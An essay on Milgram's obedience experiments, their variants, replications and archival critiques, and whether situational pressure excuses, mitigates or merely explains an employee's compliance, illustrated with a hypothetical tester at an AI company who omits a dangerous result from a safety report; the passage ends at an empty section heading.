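# Obedience Experiments and the Excuses of Employees

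## The shock experiments and the idea of an excuse

The Milgram experiments tested how far ordinary adults would go in hurting a stranger on an experimenter's orders. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, conducted them in 1961 and 1962 with roughly a thousand people. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes them as among the best-known work in the social sciences. In this literature, obedience means doing what an authority directs. Milgram measured it with a machine that appeared to give electric shocks, and he counted people as obedient if they went on to the last switch, at 450 volts. In the most famous versions, about two in three people did.

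Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have argued ever since about what this implies for blame. The question matters outside the laboratory because most adults take instructions from someone at work. An employee who alters a test record, or helps to ship a product she thinks unsafe, can say afterwards, perhaps correctly, that most people would have done the same under pressure from a boss. Whether that clears her, reduces her blame or only explains what she did depends partly on what happened at Yale and partly on moral questions that no experiment can settle.

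### One session, from the advertisement to the debriefing

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns, including postal clerks, schoolteachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter asking for volunteers for a study of memory and learning. Each was paid $4.50 and told at the start that the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

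Two men met each participant at the laboratory. The experimenter, a 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, was impassive and rather stern throughout. The other man, the learner, seemed to be a second volunteer but was a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The experimenter said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the participant and the accountant draw slips from a hat to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got the job of giving the shocks and always believed he had got it by chance.

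The learner then sat in an adjoining room, in a chair with straps and an electrode for the wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter answered that they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage. The participant then sat down in front of the generator, a panel of 30 switches rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450. The labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The experimenter gave each participant a real 45-volt shock to make the generator convincing, but the learner never received any shocks.

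The task was dull. The participant read out a list of word pairs, then read one word from each pair with four possible partners, and the learner pressed a button to pick one. After each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and give a shock one switch higher than the last. Since the learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one, the voltage climbed quickly.

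In this first version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, the twentieth switch, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent from then on. Participants usually turned to the experimenter here for guidance, and he told them to wait five to ten seconds, treat silence as a wrong answer, and go up a switch.

The experimenter had four scripted prods for participants who hesitated. He first asked them politely to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then called it "absolutely essential", and finally said, "You have no other choice, you must go on." He moved to the next prod only when the previous one had failed, and started again from the first at each new hesitation. If the participant still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The experimenter also had two other replies ready. If asked about injury, he repeated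 the line about tissue damage, and if told that the learner wanted to stop, he said that the lesson had to go on whether the learner liked it or not.

The fourth prod was false. As Milgram pointed out, the experimenter had no special power to enforce his commands, and a participant who left would have lost no money and suffered no punishment. Some participants saw this. *The Perils of Obedience* describes Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician who took part in a later version with spoken protests. At 210 volts she said she did not think they should continue. When the experimenter told her she had no other choice, she answered that they were there of their own free will, and the session ended.

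After each session the staff interviewed the participant and had him rate how painful the last shocks had been. The average rating was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. The staff also arranged a friendly reconciliation with the learner, which Milgram called the "dehoax".

Of the 40 men, 26 went to 450 volts. The other 14 refused between 300 and 375 volts, five of them as soon as the pounding began. Very few in either group were comfortable. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, the philosopher John Doris remarks that the obedience was strikingly conflicted. This matters for blame because it is hard to attribute the conduct to cruelty or indifference when the person is visibly miserable about it. But the misery also makes the conduct harder to excuse, since a man who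 groans as he presses the switch has noticed that something is wrong.

Popular retellings usually have the learner screaming about his heart, which comes from a different version. The baseline condition, with the learner in another room and the experimenter present, had several forms. A table in Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* shows that 65 per cent of participants (26 of 40) obeyed fully when the learner pounded on the wall, 62.5 per cent when he protested aloud, and 65 per cent (again 26 of 40) when he also mentioned a heart condition. In that last version, he demanded to be let out at 150 volts and was screaming by 270. The rate of full obedience hardly changed whether the learner thumped the wall twice or begged. Other changes to the set-up affected it a great deal, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025)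 notes that only some of Milgram's 24 conditions produced a clear majority at 450 volts.

### What people expected, and what they expect of themselves

Before publishing, Milgram described the experiment to people who did not know the outcome. Fourteen Yale psychology students, asked how 100 imaginary Americans would behave, predicted on average that 1.2 would continue to the highest shock; the highest prediction was three. Forty psychiatrists were even less accurate. According to Milgram, they thought most people would stop by 150 volts, 4 per cent would reach 300, and about one in a thousand would use the highest shock. In a letter that Blass quotes, Milgram wrote with some relish that the psychiatrists had been wrong by a factor of 500.

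The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Lee Ross, who in 1977 named the "fundamental attribution error", the general habit of giving too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when explaining or predicting conduct. When asked who would give a stranger 450 volts, the psychiatrists looked for a type of person, and such people are rare. Situationism, the broader view that grew up around findings like this one, holds that the situation explains conduct more, and character less, than people suppose.

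For Doris, situationism is about the unsettling cases where the pressure looks slight compared with the conduct it produces, since everyone already knew that torture breaks people. His examples include a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, who sent students at a theological seminary past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were running late. Doris disputes the idea that people typically have very general traits, such as compassion, that show reliably across all sorts of situations, though he does not deny that people have personalities.

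The psychiatrists' forecast is weaker evidence for the attribution error than textbooks tend to imply. In 1971 another psychologist, Don Mixon, read Milgram's published method aloud and asked how 100 American men would behave. On average, women guessed that about 34 would obey fully, and men guessed 44. Mixon could shift the predictions almost anywhere by altering the details. Nobody forecast full obedience when his description made it plain that the learner was in danger, and 90 per cent did when it played down the signs of harm. On this reading, which Blass takes seriously, the early forecasters had pictured a more obviously dangerous situation than the participants believed they were in, rather than ignoring the situation. That criticism of the forecasts seems fair. It doesn't change the fact that 26 men obeyed fully, though it raises a question about what they thought they were doing,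 which critics of the data have since pressed hard.

A better-supported finding is that people expect to stop sooner than the average person would. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) showed the procedure to 564 Polish adults and asked for the last switch that they, and the average person, would press. The answers averaged 102 volts for themselves and 182 for the average person. Those who already knew about Milgram's work gave higher estimates for the average person (203 volts, against 161 among those who did not) but not significantly different estimates for themselves. Philip Mazzocco and colleagues found much the same with 414 adults, as Neuroscience News reported in *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*. On a dial from 1 to 31, people expected to quit at about 7 and thought the average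 person would last until about 12. Telling half of them the 65 per cent result beforehand raised their estimates for others but left their estimates for themselves roughly unchanged.

So a bystander who condemns a compliant employee has poor grounds for being confident that he would have refused. He may still be right that she did wrong and is to blame for it.

### Four things to say about a wrong

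"It's an explanation, not an excuse" is a familiar rebuke. Levy begins *Does Situationism Excuse?*, a 2015 law review article, by remarking that few people who use the rebuke could say what the difference is. Suppose, for example, that a tester at a frontier AI company (one of the companies that build the most capable general AI systems) finds that a new model sometimes gives workable instructions for something dangerous. Her manager tells her to leave the result out of the safety report for outside reviewers. She does, and the company releases the model on schedule.

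An *explanation* is an account of why the employee did it, for example that the manager insisted, her colleagues had already signed, and she dislikes scenes. All of this can be true and she can still be entirely to blame.

A *justification* makes the act itself permissible. If the reviewers already had the full result through a confidential channel, and printing it in a widely circulated report would have spread the instructions, then leaving it out was the right thing to do and needs no forgiveness.

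An *excuse* removes blame for an act that remains wrong. Suppose the manager had shown the employee a forged retest in which the fault had disappeared, and she had no reason to doubt it. Misleading the reviewers about a dangerous model would still have been wrong, but the manager would be to blame.

*Mitigation* reduces blame without removing it. Suppose there was no forgery and she knew the result was real, but she had been working for twenty hours and the manager had hinted that her job was at risk. Most people would still blame her, but less than they would blame a rested colleague who did it for a bonus.

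Philosophers commonly trace the distinction between justification and excuse to J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses", as *Being Fully Excused* recounts. The distinction depends on two judgements that Kelly separates in *What Is an Excuse?*: that an act was wrong, and that the agent is to blame for it. Someone who offers an excuse accepts the first but disputes the second. The line between excuse and mitigation is more contested. In *Excuse without Exculpation*, Sliwa (2020) collects definitions from several philosophers who hold that an excuse removes blame completely, and she argues that they are mistaken. She thinks excuses vary in strength: a crippling migraine is a better excuse for missing a friend's birthday than a slight headache. Keeping "excuse" for what removes blame completely and "mitigation" for what only lessens it is convenient, but Sliwa is right that people who ask only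 whether blame is removed tend to overlook cases where it is reduced.

### The excuse argument

The defence that people build on Milgram's findings runs roughly like this:

1. Most ordinary people comply when an authority puts them under pressure of this kind.
2. So nobody could fairly have expected an employee who complied under such pressure to refuse.
3. A person is to blame for complying only if others could fairly have expected her to refuse.
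4. So the employee is not to blame, or is less to blame.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about what people do, so experiments can support or undermine it. Step 2 also depends on an empirical claim, because the words "such pressure" apply only if the employee's situation resembles the laboratory in the ways that matter. The psychologist V. Lee Hamilton thought it often does. In a passage that Blass quotes, she compared Milgram's participants to corporate employees who make unsafe products and assume the company could not really be endangering customers for profit. She thought these employees were a closer match than a soldier ordered to shoot civilians.

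The rest of step 2 is a moral claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. The word "expect" makes the move from step 1 look easier than it is, because it can refer to a prediction or a demand. A commuter who expects the train to be late is making a prediction. When she expects the conductor not to steal her bag, she is making a demand, which would stay fair even if theft by conductors became common. Milgram's numbers bear on what we can predict people will do, but the argument needs them to bear on what we can fairly demand of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) points to a similar ambiguity in "normal" mental health, which can mean the condition most people are in or the condition of being well. Data alone can settle only what is normal in the first sense.

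Step 3 is also a moral claim, and it has respectable support. Levy argues that the recognised excuses in criminal law, such as duress and insanity, rest on the idea that we should not blame or punish people whom we could not reasonably expect to have acted better. He opposes adding situationism to those excuses, though he allows that it arguably does remove moral responsibility. As worded, however, step 3 yields only the stronger half of the conclusion, because it sets a threshold that either excuses the employee fully or not at all. The milder conclusion, that she is less to blame, requires replacing step 3 with a principle that comes in degrees: the harder it was to refuse, and the less others could fairly demand that she refuse, the less blame she deserves for going along.

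## What made participants obey more or less

The excuse argument starts from the claim that most ordinary people comply under this kind of pressure. That was true in the baseline condition, where about two in three participants went to 450 volts. But Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, and the share of participants who obeyed fully ranged from one in 40 to 37 in 40.

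Many of these versions are little known. Milgram's 1974 book covered 18 of them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked ten social psychology textbooks and found that they referred to an average of 7.6 versions, and that nine versions appeared in none of them. The paper then analysed the versions together, using counts from Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. It left out two versions in which going to 450 volts would have meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in the remaining 21 versions, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the last switch.

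The table gives seven of the results. It describes each version in words because the archive and Milgram's book number them differently.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Baseline: learner protests aloud from another room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
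| Experimenter absent, giving orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Participant free to choose the shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

A majority obeyed fully in eight of the 21 versions, exactly half in one, and a minority in the other twelve. People don't have a fixed level of obedience that the experiment could measure. The overall rate of 43.6 per cent depends on which versions Milgram ran, and a few more with the learner in the room would have lowered it. Scientific American described the studies as "about both obedience and disobedience". *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from July 2026, accepts that the experiments show the influence of situations, but rejects them as a settled verdict on human nature.

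### What the regression does

Milgram's groups were small, so a difference in obedience between two versions of the experiment may not be due to what he changed. With 40 participants, the margin of error on a rate near one half is about 15 percentage points either way, and with 20 it is about 22.

To speed up the work, Milgram hired a second experimenter and a second learner, who followed the same script as the first pair in the version with the heart condition. Of 40 participants in each group, 26 obeyed fully with the first pair and 20 with the second. Milgram reasonably concluded that the actors' personalities mattered little. But if a new cast or luck can shift the result by six people, other gaps of about that size are hard to interpret. For example, when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed, and textbooks often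 cite the drop as proof that Yale's prestige partly explained the obedience there.

Haslam and colleagues tried to do better by coding every version on 14 features, such as whether the experimenter stayed in the room and how close the learner sat. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no. In outline, if p is the probability that a participant goes to 450 volts, the model is:

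log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Each x records whether a feature was present (or, for the learner's closeness, to what degree), and each b is the estimated effect of that feature when the others stay the same. The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of obeying. For example, the absence of any explicit order to raise the shocks had a weight of −2.79, which divides the odds by about 16. If 25 of 40 people obey under orders, the odds are five to three, and dividing them by 16 gives an obedience rate of roughly one in eleven.

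Eight of the 14 features had a statistically significant effect on obedience. Participants obeyed less when nobody explicitly ordered them to raise the shocks, two experimenters disagreed, the experimenter was out of the room, the learner was nearer, the learner was a friend or relative, or two actors posing as fellow participants had already refused. They obeyed more when someone else pressed the switch and, surprisingly, when the person in charge was not a scientist. The participant's sex, the learner's heart condition and the move to Bridgeport made no detectable difference.

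These results are less exact than they look. Milgram designed his versions largely ad hoc, and four of the eight reliable features (disagreement, friendship, refusing peers and another person at the switch) each appear in only one version. The regression cannot separate the effect of such a feature from that of anything else peculiar to that version. It also cannot show how features combine when Milgram never combined them, so nobody knows what people would have done to a friend with the experimenter out of the room. The calculation uses 740 people, but the features differ only between versions, so in effect it uses 14 features to explain 21 rates, and the stated levels of confidence are probably too high.

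The regression can also fail to detect real effects. In one version, the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and the experimenter then ignored that condition. Sixteen of 40 participants obeyed fully, nine fewer than in the baseline version with spoken protests, but the difference was not statistically significant in the regression.

Elms (2009), who worked as Milgram's assistant, recalls assigning equal percentages of the various ages and occupations to each version, which makes it less likely that obedience differed between versions because the participants did. A change in the experimenter is harder to rule out. *The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About* (2022) reports that he became more insistent as the months went by, based on recordings in the archive. So a late version may differ from an early one in the experimenter's insistence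 as well as in the feature Milgram meant to change.

### Distance from the learner

The clearest pattern is that participants obeyed less when the learner was nearer. When the learner shouted from the next room, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When he was a few feet away, 16 did. In another version, the learner felt a shock only while his hand was on a metal plate, and at 150 volts he refused to put it there. The experimenter then told the participant to force the hand down, and 12 of 40 did so up to 450 volts.

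Participants in the next room could hear the learner demanding to get out, so they knew what he wanted. Milgram suggested that a person behind a wall is easier to put out of mind, and that people find it embarrassing to hurt someone who can see them do it. One participant told Milgram that he had begun to forget there was a man out there, even though he could hear the learner.

Distance explains much of the obedience, but it is a poor excuse by itself. Not being able to see the victim is a weak defence for someone who could hear him screaming. Distance excuses a person only when it keeps them from knowing about the harm, as it may in a large company, and in that case their ignorance is the excuse.

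The version with friends and relatives supports the same conclusion. The two people in each pair had known each other for at least two years. They included neighbours, workmates, a brother-in-law and a son. Milgram's staff secretly told the learner what was going on and coached him on how to react. Only three of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. One of those who refused suspected that the shocks were fake but would not take the chance. Another was so determined to get through the locked door to his friend that the experimenter hurriedly stopped the session.

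In his notes, Milgram called this version as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as could be found, but he never published it. The psychologists François Rochat and Andre Modigliani found it in his papers and reported it in 1997. It was one of the last versions Milgram ran, when the experimenter was at his most insistent, so a less insistent experimenter can't explain the low rate. With only 20 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent, but even 38 per cent is well below the baseline.

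*The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About* uses the result against Doris and other philosophers who doubt that people have broad character traits. It describes friendship as a settled disposition that held firm in a situation Milgram had designed to break down resistance. A situationist can answer that the identity of the person in the chair is a feature of the situation like any other, and that Doris never denied narrow dispositions such as loyalty to a particular friend. That reply seems right as far as it goes, but a situationist who gives it must still accept that people resisted the experimenter's pressure when they cared enough about the person in the chair. This matters for the excuse argument because it means the pressure was not so strong that hardly anyone could resist it.

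### The experimenter and his orders

Haslam and colleagues found that features relating to the experimenter and features relating to the learner predicted obedience in Milgram's experiments about equally well, with a slight edge for the experimenter. They conclude that an account of obedience must be incomplete if it considers only the power of authority or only indifference to the victim.

When the experimenter gave his first instructions in person and then left, issuing further orders by telephone, the number of participants who obeyed fully fell to nine of 40. In a similar version with recorded instructions, it was 15 of 40. Some of the participants he left alone kept pressing the lowest switch while assuring him over the telephone that they were raising the voltage as instructed. They evidently wanted to spare the learner but chose to lie to the experimenter rather than tell him so.

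The drop was even larger when participants were not ordered to increase the shocks. In one version the experimenter told them they could use any switch for each of the learner's 30 mistakes. The average choice was between the third and fourth switches, or roughly 54 volts. Of the 40 participants, 28 never went beyond 75 volts, where the learner first grunted, and 38 never went beyond 150, where he first protested strongly. One of the remaining two stopped at 375 volts and the other went to 450.

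When participants were free to choose the shock level, nearly all of them kept it low, even though they had the same machine, learner and permission to give shocks. This is good evidence against the theory that the experiment merely gave people permission to be cruel. It also suggests that ordinary people could judge for themselves that 450 volts was too much. But an order implies that the thing ordered is acceptable, so a participant who trusted the scientist might have set his own judgement aside.

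People who are free to choose do not always avoid harming others. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports a 2022 experiment in which participants freely decided, on each of 60 trials, whether to have another person give a victim a shock. They asked for about 22 shocks on average, and individual totals ranged from 0 to 60. Milgram's free-choice result concerns severe shocks to a man who was protesting, so it does not support a general claim about human kindness.

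It is less clear how much it matters who gives the order. Milgram thought it was decisive. To test this, he had a fake phone call take the experimenter away before the experimenter had said which shocks to use. An actor posing as another volunteer then proposed, as his own idea, going up one switch after every mistake, and insisted on it. Only four of 20 participants followed him to the end. When the other 16 refused, the actor offered to take over the switches. Almost all of them objected, and five physically tried to stop him or disable the machine. One large man lifted the actor out of his chair and threw him into a corner. Participants who defied the experimenter, by contrast, stayed polite.

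Haslam and colleagues think the missing order explains this result better than the actor's low status does. They point to another version, in which the experimenter put the actor in charge of choosing the shocks and then left, and 11 of 20 participants obeyed fully. In the regression, having a peer in charge even appeared to raise obedience, but they warn that this may be unreliable. The experimenter was absent in both versions with a peer in charge, and in one he had given no explicit order. The weights for those two features put the predicted rates far below the actual ones, and the weight for having a peer in charge makes up the difference. The safer reading is that a volunteer with no standing of his own got much more obedience when the experimenter had given him some authority, which is roughly the position of the people who give most employees their instructions.

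Divided authority had a larger effect. Milgram had two experimenters in identical coats disagree at 150 volts, one telling the participant to stop and the other telling him to go on. Of the 20 participants, 18 stopped at that moment. Scientific American counts this among the versions in which nobody reached 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues put the number at four of 20 because they used a second part of the session, the first having ended too early for anyone to get that far. On either count, the experimenters' disagreement stopped a larger share of participants than the learner's screams did in the baseline condition.

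### When someone else presses the switch

Obedience was highest in the version where the participant read out the word pairs while another volunteer, really an actor, gave the shocks. Thirty-seven of 40 participants continued to the end. None of the ten textbooks mentioned this version.

This version of Milgram's experiment is the one that most resembles the contribution of one employee among many. An engineer at a frontier AI company who prepares the test data for a model she thinks is dangerous does not decide to release it, and may never deal with anyone who does. But her work helps make the release possible, as reading out the words made the shocks possible.

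These participants did a supporting job and decided nothing about the shocks, so *Only giving orders*, a 2018 study, is not quite right to cite the result as a case of people watching somebody else carry out their decision. The study's own experiment found that people who gave commands had a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who brings an outcome about, whether the outcome was harmful or harmless. This finding applies more to managers than to the people who work under them.

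Another part of the 2022 experiment on commands offers a closer parallel. In 30 of 60 trials, the experimenter ordered participants to pass on an instruction to shock the victim. Thirteen of the 48 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim. But the number of shocks hardly fell, because participants still passed on the instruction 27.54 times on average.

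Milgram's figure of 37 probably overstates the effect of indirectness, because that version changed two things at once. The participant had an easier job, and a colleague beside him was visibly willing to press the switch. In a different version, the participant gave the shocks himself while two actors urged him to obey, and 29 of 40 continued to the end. The easier job adds about 20 percentage points compared with that version, and about 30 compared with the baseline condition. Even the smaller difference is large, but the comparison is rough because the actors actively pressed the participant to go on.

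Some of these participants may have thought, with some justification, that reading out words was less serious than giving shocks, or that the session would go on without them. Milgram drew the bleaker conclusion that the manager of a destructive organisation needs only a few callous people for the violent work and can fill the other posts with people who would never do it themselves.

Compliance rose in this version because the job had become easier to live with, while walking out would have had no worse consequences for the participant than before. The excuse argument treats widespread compliance as a sign that the pressure was too great for anyone to fairly expect refusal. So although the argument's most impressive number comes from this version, that number doesn't support it in the way it needs to.

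## How well the classic experiments have held up

No university ethics board would now approve Milgram's procedure as he ran it, so later researchers have tested obedience with gentler versions. Others have studied the tapes and papers in the Yale archive to find out what happened in the original sessions. The gentler versions mostly support the claim that ordinary people comply readily, but the archive makes it much less clear what Milgram's participants thought they were complying with.

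### Repeats that stop at 150 volts

The psychologist Jerry Burger ran the best-known repeat in 2006. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, took the version with the heart condition and ended it at 150 volts, just after the learner first demands to be let out. He counted participants as obedient if they were ready to carry on. In Milgram's original, 33 of 40 men went past that point, and 26 of the 33 (79 per cent) continued to 450 volts, so Burger thought the choice at 150 would be a fair guide to the rest. Of the 40 adults in his main version, 28 were ready to continue. (Another 30 first watched a supposed fellow participant refuse.)

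The rate was 70 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's experiment. The difference is not statistically significant, and Uzelac and Yang conclude in *Obedience to Authority* that obedience has stayed largely the same. But each group had only 40 people, so the figures are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 30 percentage points.

Burger's version stopped at 150 volts, so it shows how many people will carry on after a first clear protest but not how many would reach 450. Multiplying Burger's 70 per cent by Milgram's 79 per cent gives an estimate of about 55 per cent, but this assumes that people who ignore the first protest today would ignore the screams as often as people did in 1961. Someone who would have stopped at the first scream counts as obedient in Burger's version. Elms notes that 150 volts was the most common stopping point in eight of the original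 versions, but that 63 per cent of those who refused stopped at some other level. He calls the shortened procedure "obedience lite", and his main complaint is that it leaves out what made the original so disturbing, which was that people kept going despite their own visible distress.

Burger also turned away anyone who had heard of Milgram's work or seemed likely to react badly, and he gave a sample shock of only 15 volts, which Elms compares to a tickle. Elms suspects that all three changes raised obedience. Burger's repeated assurances that participants could leave and keep their pay should have lowered it. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, and the psychologist Arthur Miller, whom Medical Xpress (2008) quotes, thought the two studies differed too much for a precise comparison. More narrowly, Burger's study still shows that most of its adult participants, who knew they were free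 to go, were ready to keep shocking a man who had asked to be released.

In Poland, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues used the same ten switches with 80 people in 2015, and 90 per cent pressed them all. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but Uzelac and Yang explain that so few withdrew that this could easily be chance. In another Polish experiment, reported in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, half the participants expected to change places with the learner afterwards. This made no detectable difference, as 18 of those 20 pressed all ten switches, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap.

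*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, from October 2025, tested whether people would be more reluctant to hurt someone they had taught. In the standard role, the participant tested a learner who had memorised eight pairs of syllables by himself. In the other role, the participant spent about eight minutes teaching him the pairs before testing him. Four of 40 refused in the standard role and nine of 40 after teaching. This difference may well be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the paper's own Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about seven to one, so its suggestion that teaching increases refusal seems too strong. There is better evidence that teaching makes people hesitate, because participants who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods from the experimenter.

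The Polish rates are higher than Burger's, but they are for a milder act. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers removed the learner's demand to be let out, so participants heard grunts and cries of pain but never a request to stop. Few of them seem to have struggled much. The typical participant in the standard role needed no prods, and in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* only two of the 17 who finished the ordinary version needed any. These experiments are good evidence that people start down the row of switches easily, but they provide little evidence about people who go on while protesting, who are the ones whose blame is in dispute.

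### Repeats that go further

Other researchers found ways to run the experiment past 150 volts. For a French television documentary broadcast in 2010, Jean-Léon Beauvois and colleagues restaged it as a game show pilot, with a presenter in place of the scientist and a studio audience urging the contestant on. About four in five of the 32 contestants in the main version went to the last switch. This suggests that the authority need not be a scientist, although, unlike Milgram's participants, the contestants also faced a crowd.

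A Dutch experiment from the 1980s used hostile remarks instead of electric shocks. Participants were told to unsettle a job applicant with the remarks during a test until he failed it and lost the job, and 22 of 24 made every remark. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris count this experiment among 20 replications of Milgram's work, some close and some loose.

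In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) used Milgram's own procedure up to the highest shock by giving the participant's role to professional actors. The actors had developed their characters with a director but did not know what would happen. Fourteen actors across five versions are too few to give a meaningful rate of obedience.

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's experiment without the deception. Their learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew it. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks, three gave 19, and three stopped earlier. The other 11 received her answers only as text, with no protests, and all of them gave all 20 shocks. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Those who could see her also showed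 physical signs of stress, with average heart rates rising from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. Two of them emphasized the right answer as they read out the options, to help her.

This is worth little as a measure of obedience, because shocking a cartoon isn't wrong. It is more useful as evidence about distress, because it shows that people can become upset about shocks they know are fake.

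### What the archive shows about Milgram's methods

Milgram wanted his first published result to be striking. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) traces how he worked towards it. In a rough pilot that his students ran in November 1960, 60 per cent of participants went to the end. Milgram then built a more convincing machine, hired better actors and put a solid wall between participant and learner. In the last pilot, with the learner out of sight and silent, almost everyone finished. A rate near 100 per cent would have left no room to measure differences between versions, so Milgram had the learner pound on the wall. In the first official version, which followed, 65 per cent obeyed.

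Milgram used pilot studies to adjust the set-up until it produced a high rate of obedience. This was not dishonest, but it means that the famous 65 per cent is not an estimate of how often people obey harmful orders in general. An argument for excusing employees therefore cannot rest on the figure as if it were a natural fact about human beings.

The experimenter also strayed from his script. Early on, he ended the session after the fourth prod, as the rules required. Later he repeated prods, used them out of order and made up new ones. In one session he left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. In the version with female participants, he insisted 26 times that one woman continue. Sixty-five per cent of the women obeyed fully, the same rate as for men in the baseline condition with the heart complaint. But as Russell points out, the women faced a more relentless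 experimenter, so the equal rates do not show that the sexes are equally obedient. This is less of a problem for the earliest versions, where he kept more closely to the rules.

Milgram's published account of the debriefing was misleading too. The "dehoax" he described in 1963 did not reveal the hoax to most participants. Staff told them the labels on the machine were meant for mice and small rats, and that the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. Roughly the first 600 people therefore went home believing they had given someone real shocks, and one of them later checked the obituary columns for the learner's name. Milgram worried that word of the hoax would get around New Haven. This is a serious ethical fault in the research and a reason to check his other claims, but it does not change how many people pressed the switches.

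### Who believed in the shocks

A more serious problem for the excuse argument is that many participants may not have thought they were harming anyone. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants would have assumed a university would not let a volunteer come to serious harm, whatever they heard through the wall.

Milgram had some evidence that participants believed the shocks were real. When he asked them after revealing the deception, 80.1 per cent said they had thought the shocks were definitely or probably real. But only 56.1 per cent said they had been fully convinced. According to Milgram's 1974 book, this share was lower among those who obeyed (47.9 per cent) than among those who defied the experimenter (62.5 per cent). Since Haslam and colleagues put overall obedience at 43.6 per cent, this implies that about 37 per cent of the fully convinced obeyed to the end,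 compared with about 52 per cent of everyone else.

Gina Perry, a psychologist and historian of the experiments, and three colleagues found the same tendency in an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. Their paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reports that people who fully believed in the shocks gave lower ones on average in 18 of the 23 versions. If belief made no difference, at least 18 versions would show this pattern by chance about once in 190 tries. Similarly, an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions found that most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying they had thought the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

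Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reject disbelief as a general explanation of the results. In *Scientific American* they add that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. This is more accurate if believers include people who thought the shocks were probably real, who bring the totals to about 74 per cent of the obedient and 85 per cent of the defiant. They also ask why people would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake. Slater's study complicates this argument because its participants were distressed even though they had no doubt that the woman was unreal, although their distress was much milder than some of what Milgram described.

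Participants who said afterward that they had doubted the shocks were real may have been excusing themselves. A man who has just gone to 450 volts has a strong motive to decide that he never quite believed the shocks were real. His doubts may then be a result of his obedience rather than its cause, and statements made after the session cannot show which came first.

What people doubted also matters. Some thought the experiment was staged. Others seem to have accepted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but did no lasting damage, so they could say afterwards that the learner had not really been harmed. But participants in Milgram's first version rated the last shocks close to the top of the pain scale. Anyone who sincerely gave that rating thought he was causing a man agony, even if he expected him to recover.

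Russell goes further and argues that Milgram never needed participants to be certain the shocks were real. The learner was behind a wall, so nobody could know that he was safe, and a participant who carried on because he suspected a trick was still risking the learner's life. Some participants saw it this way, including the man who doubted the shocks but would not take a chance with his friend.

Russell is right that doubt does not excuse the participants, but he treats all doubt alike. A participant who was nearly certain that Yale was keeping the learner safe took a smaller risk, and on better grounds, than one who thought the screams were probably real. The experiments therefore show less than Milgram claimed about people's willingness to do what they know to be terrible, and more about their willingness to risk a stranger's safety on an institution's word. Employees are often in the same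 position. A tester who leaves a dangerous result out of a safety report usually does not know that anyone will get hurt, and she may tell herself that the company would not release the model if the problem were serious.

### Broken rules in the obedient sessions

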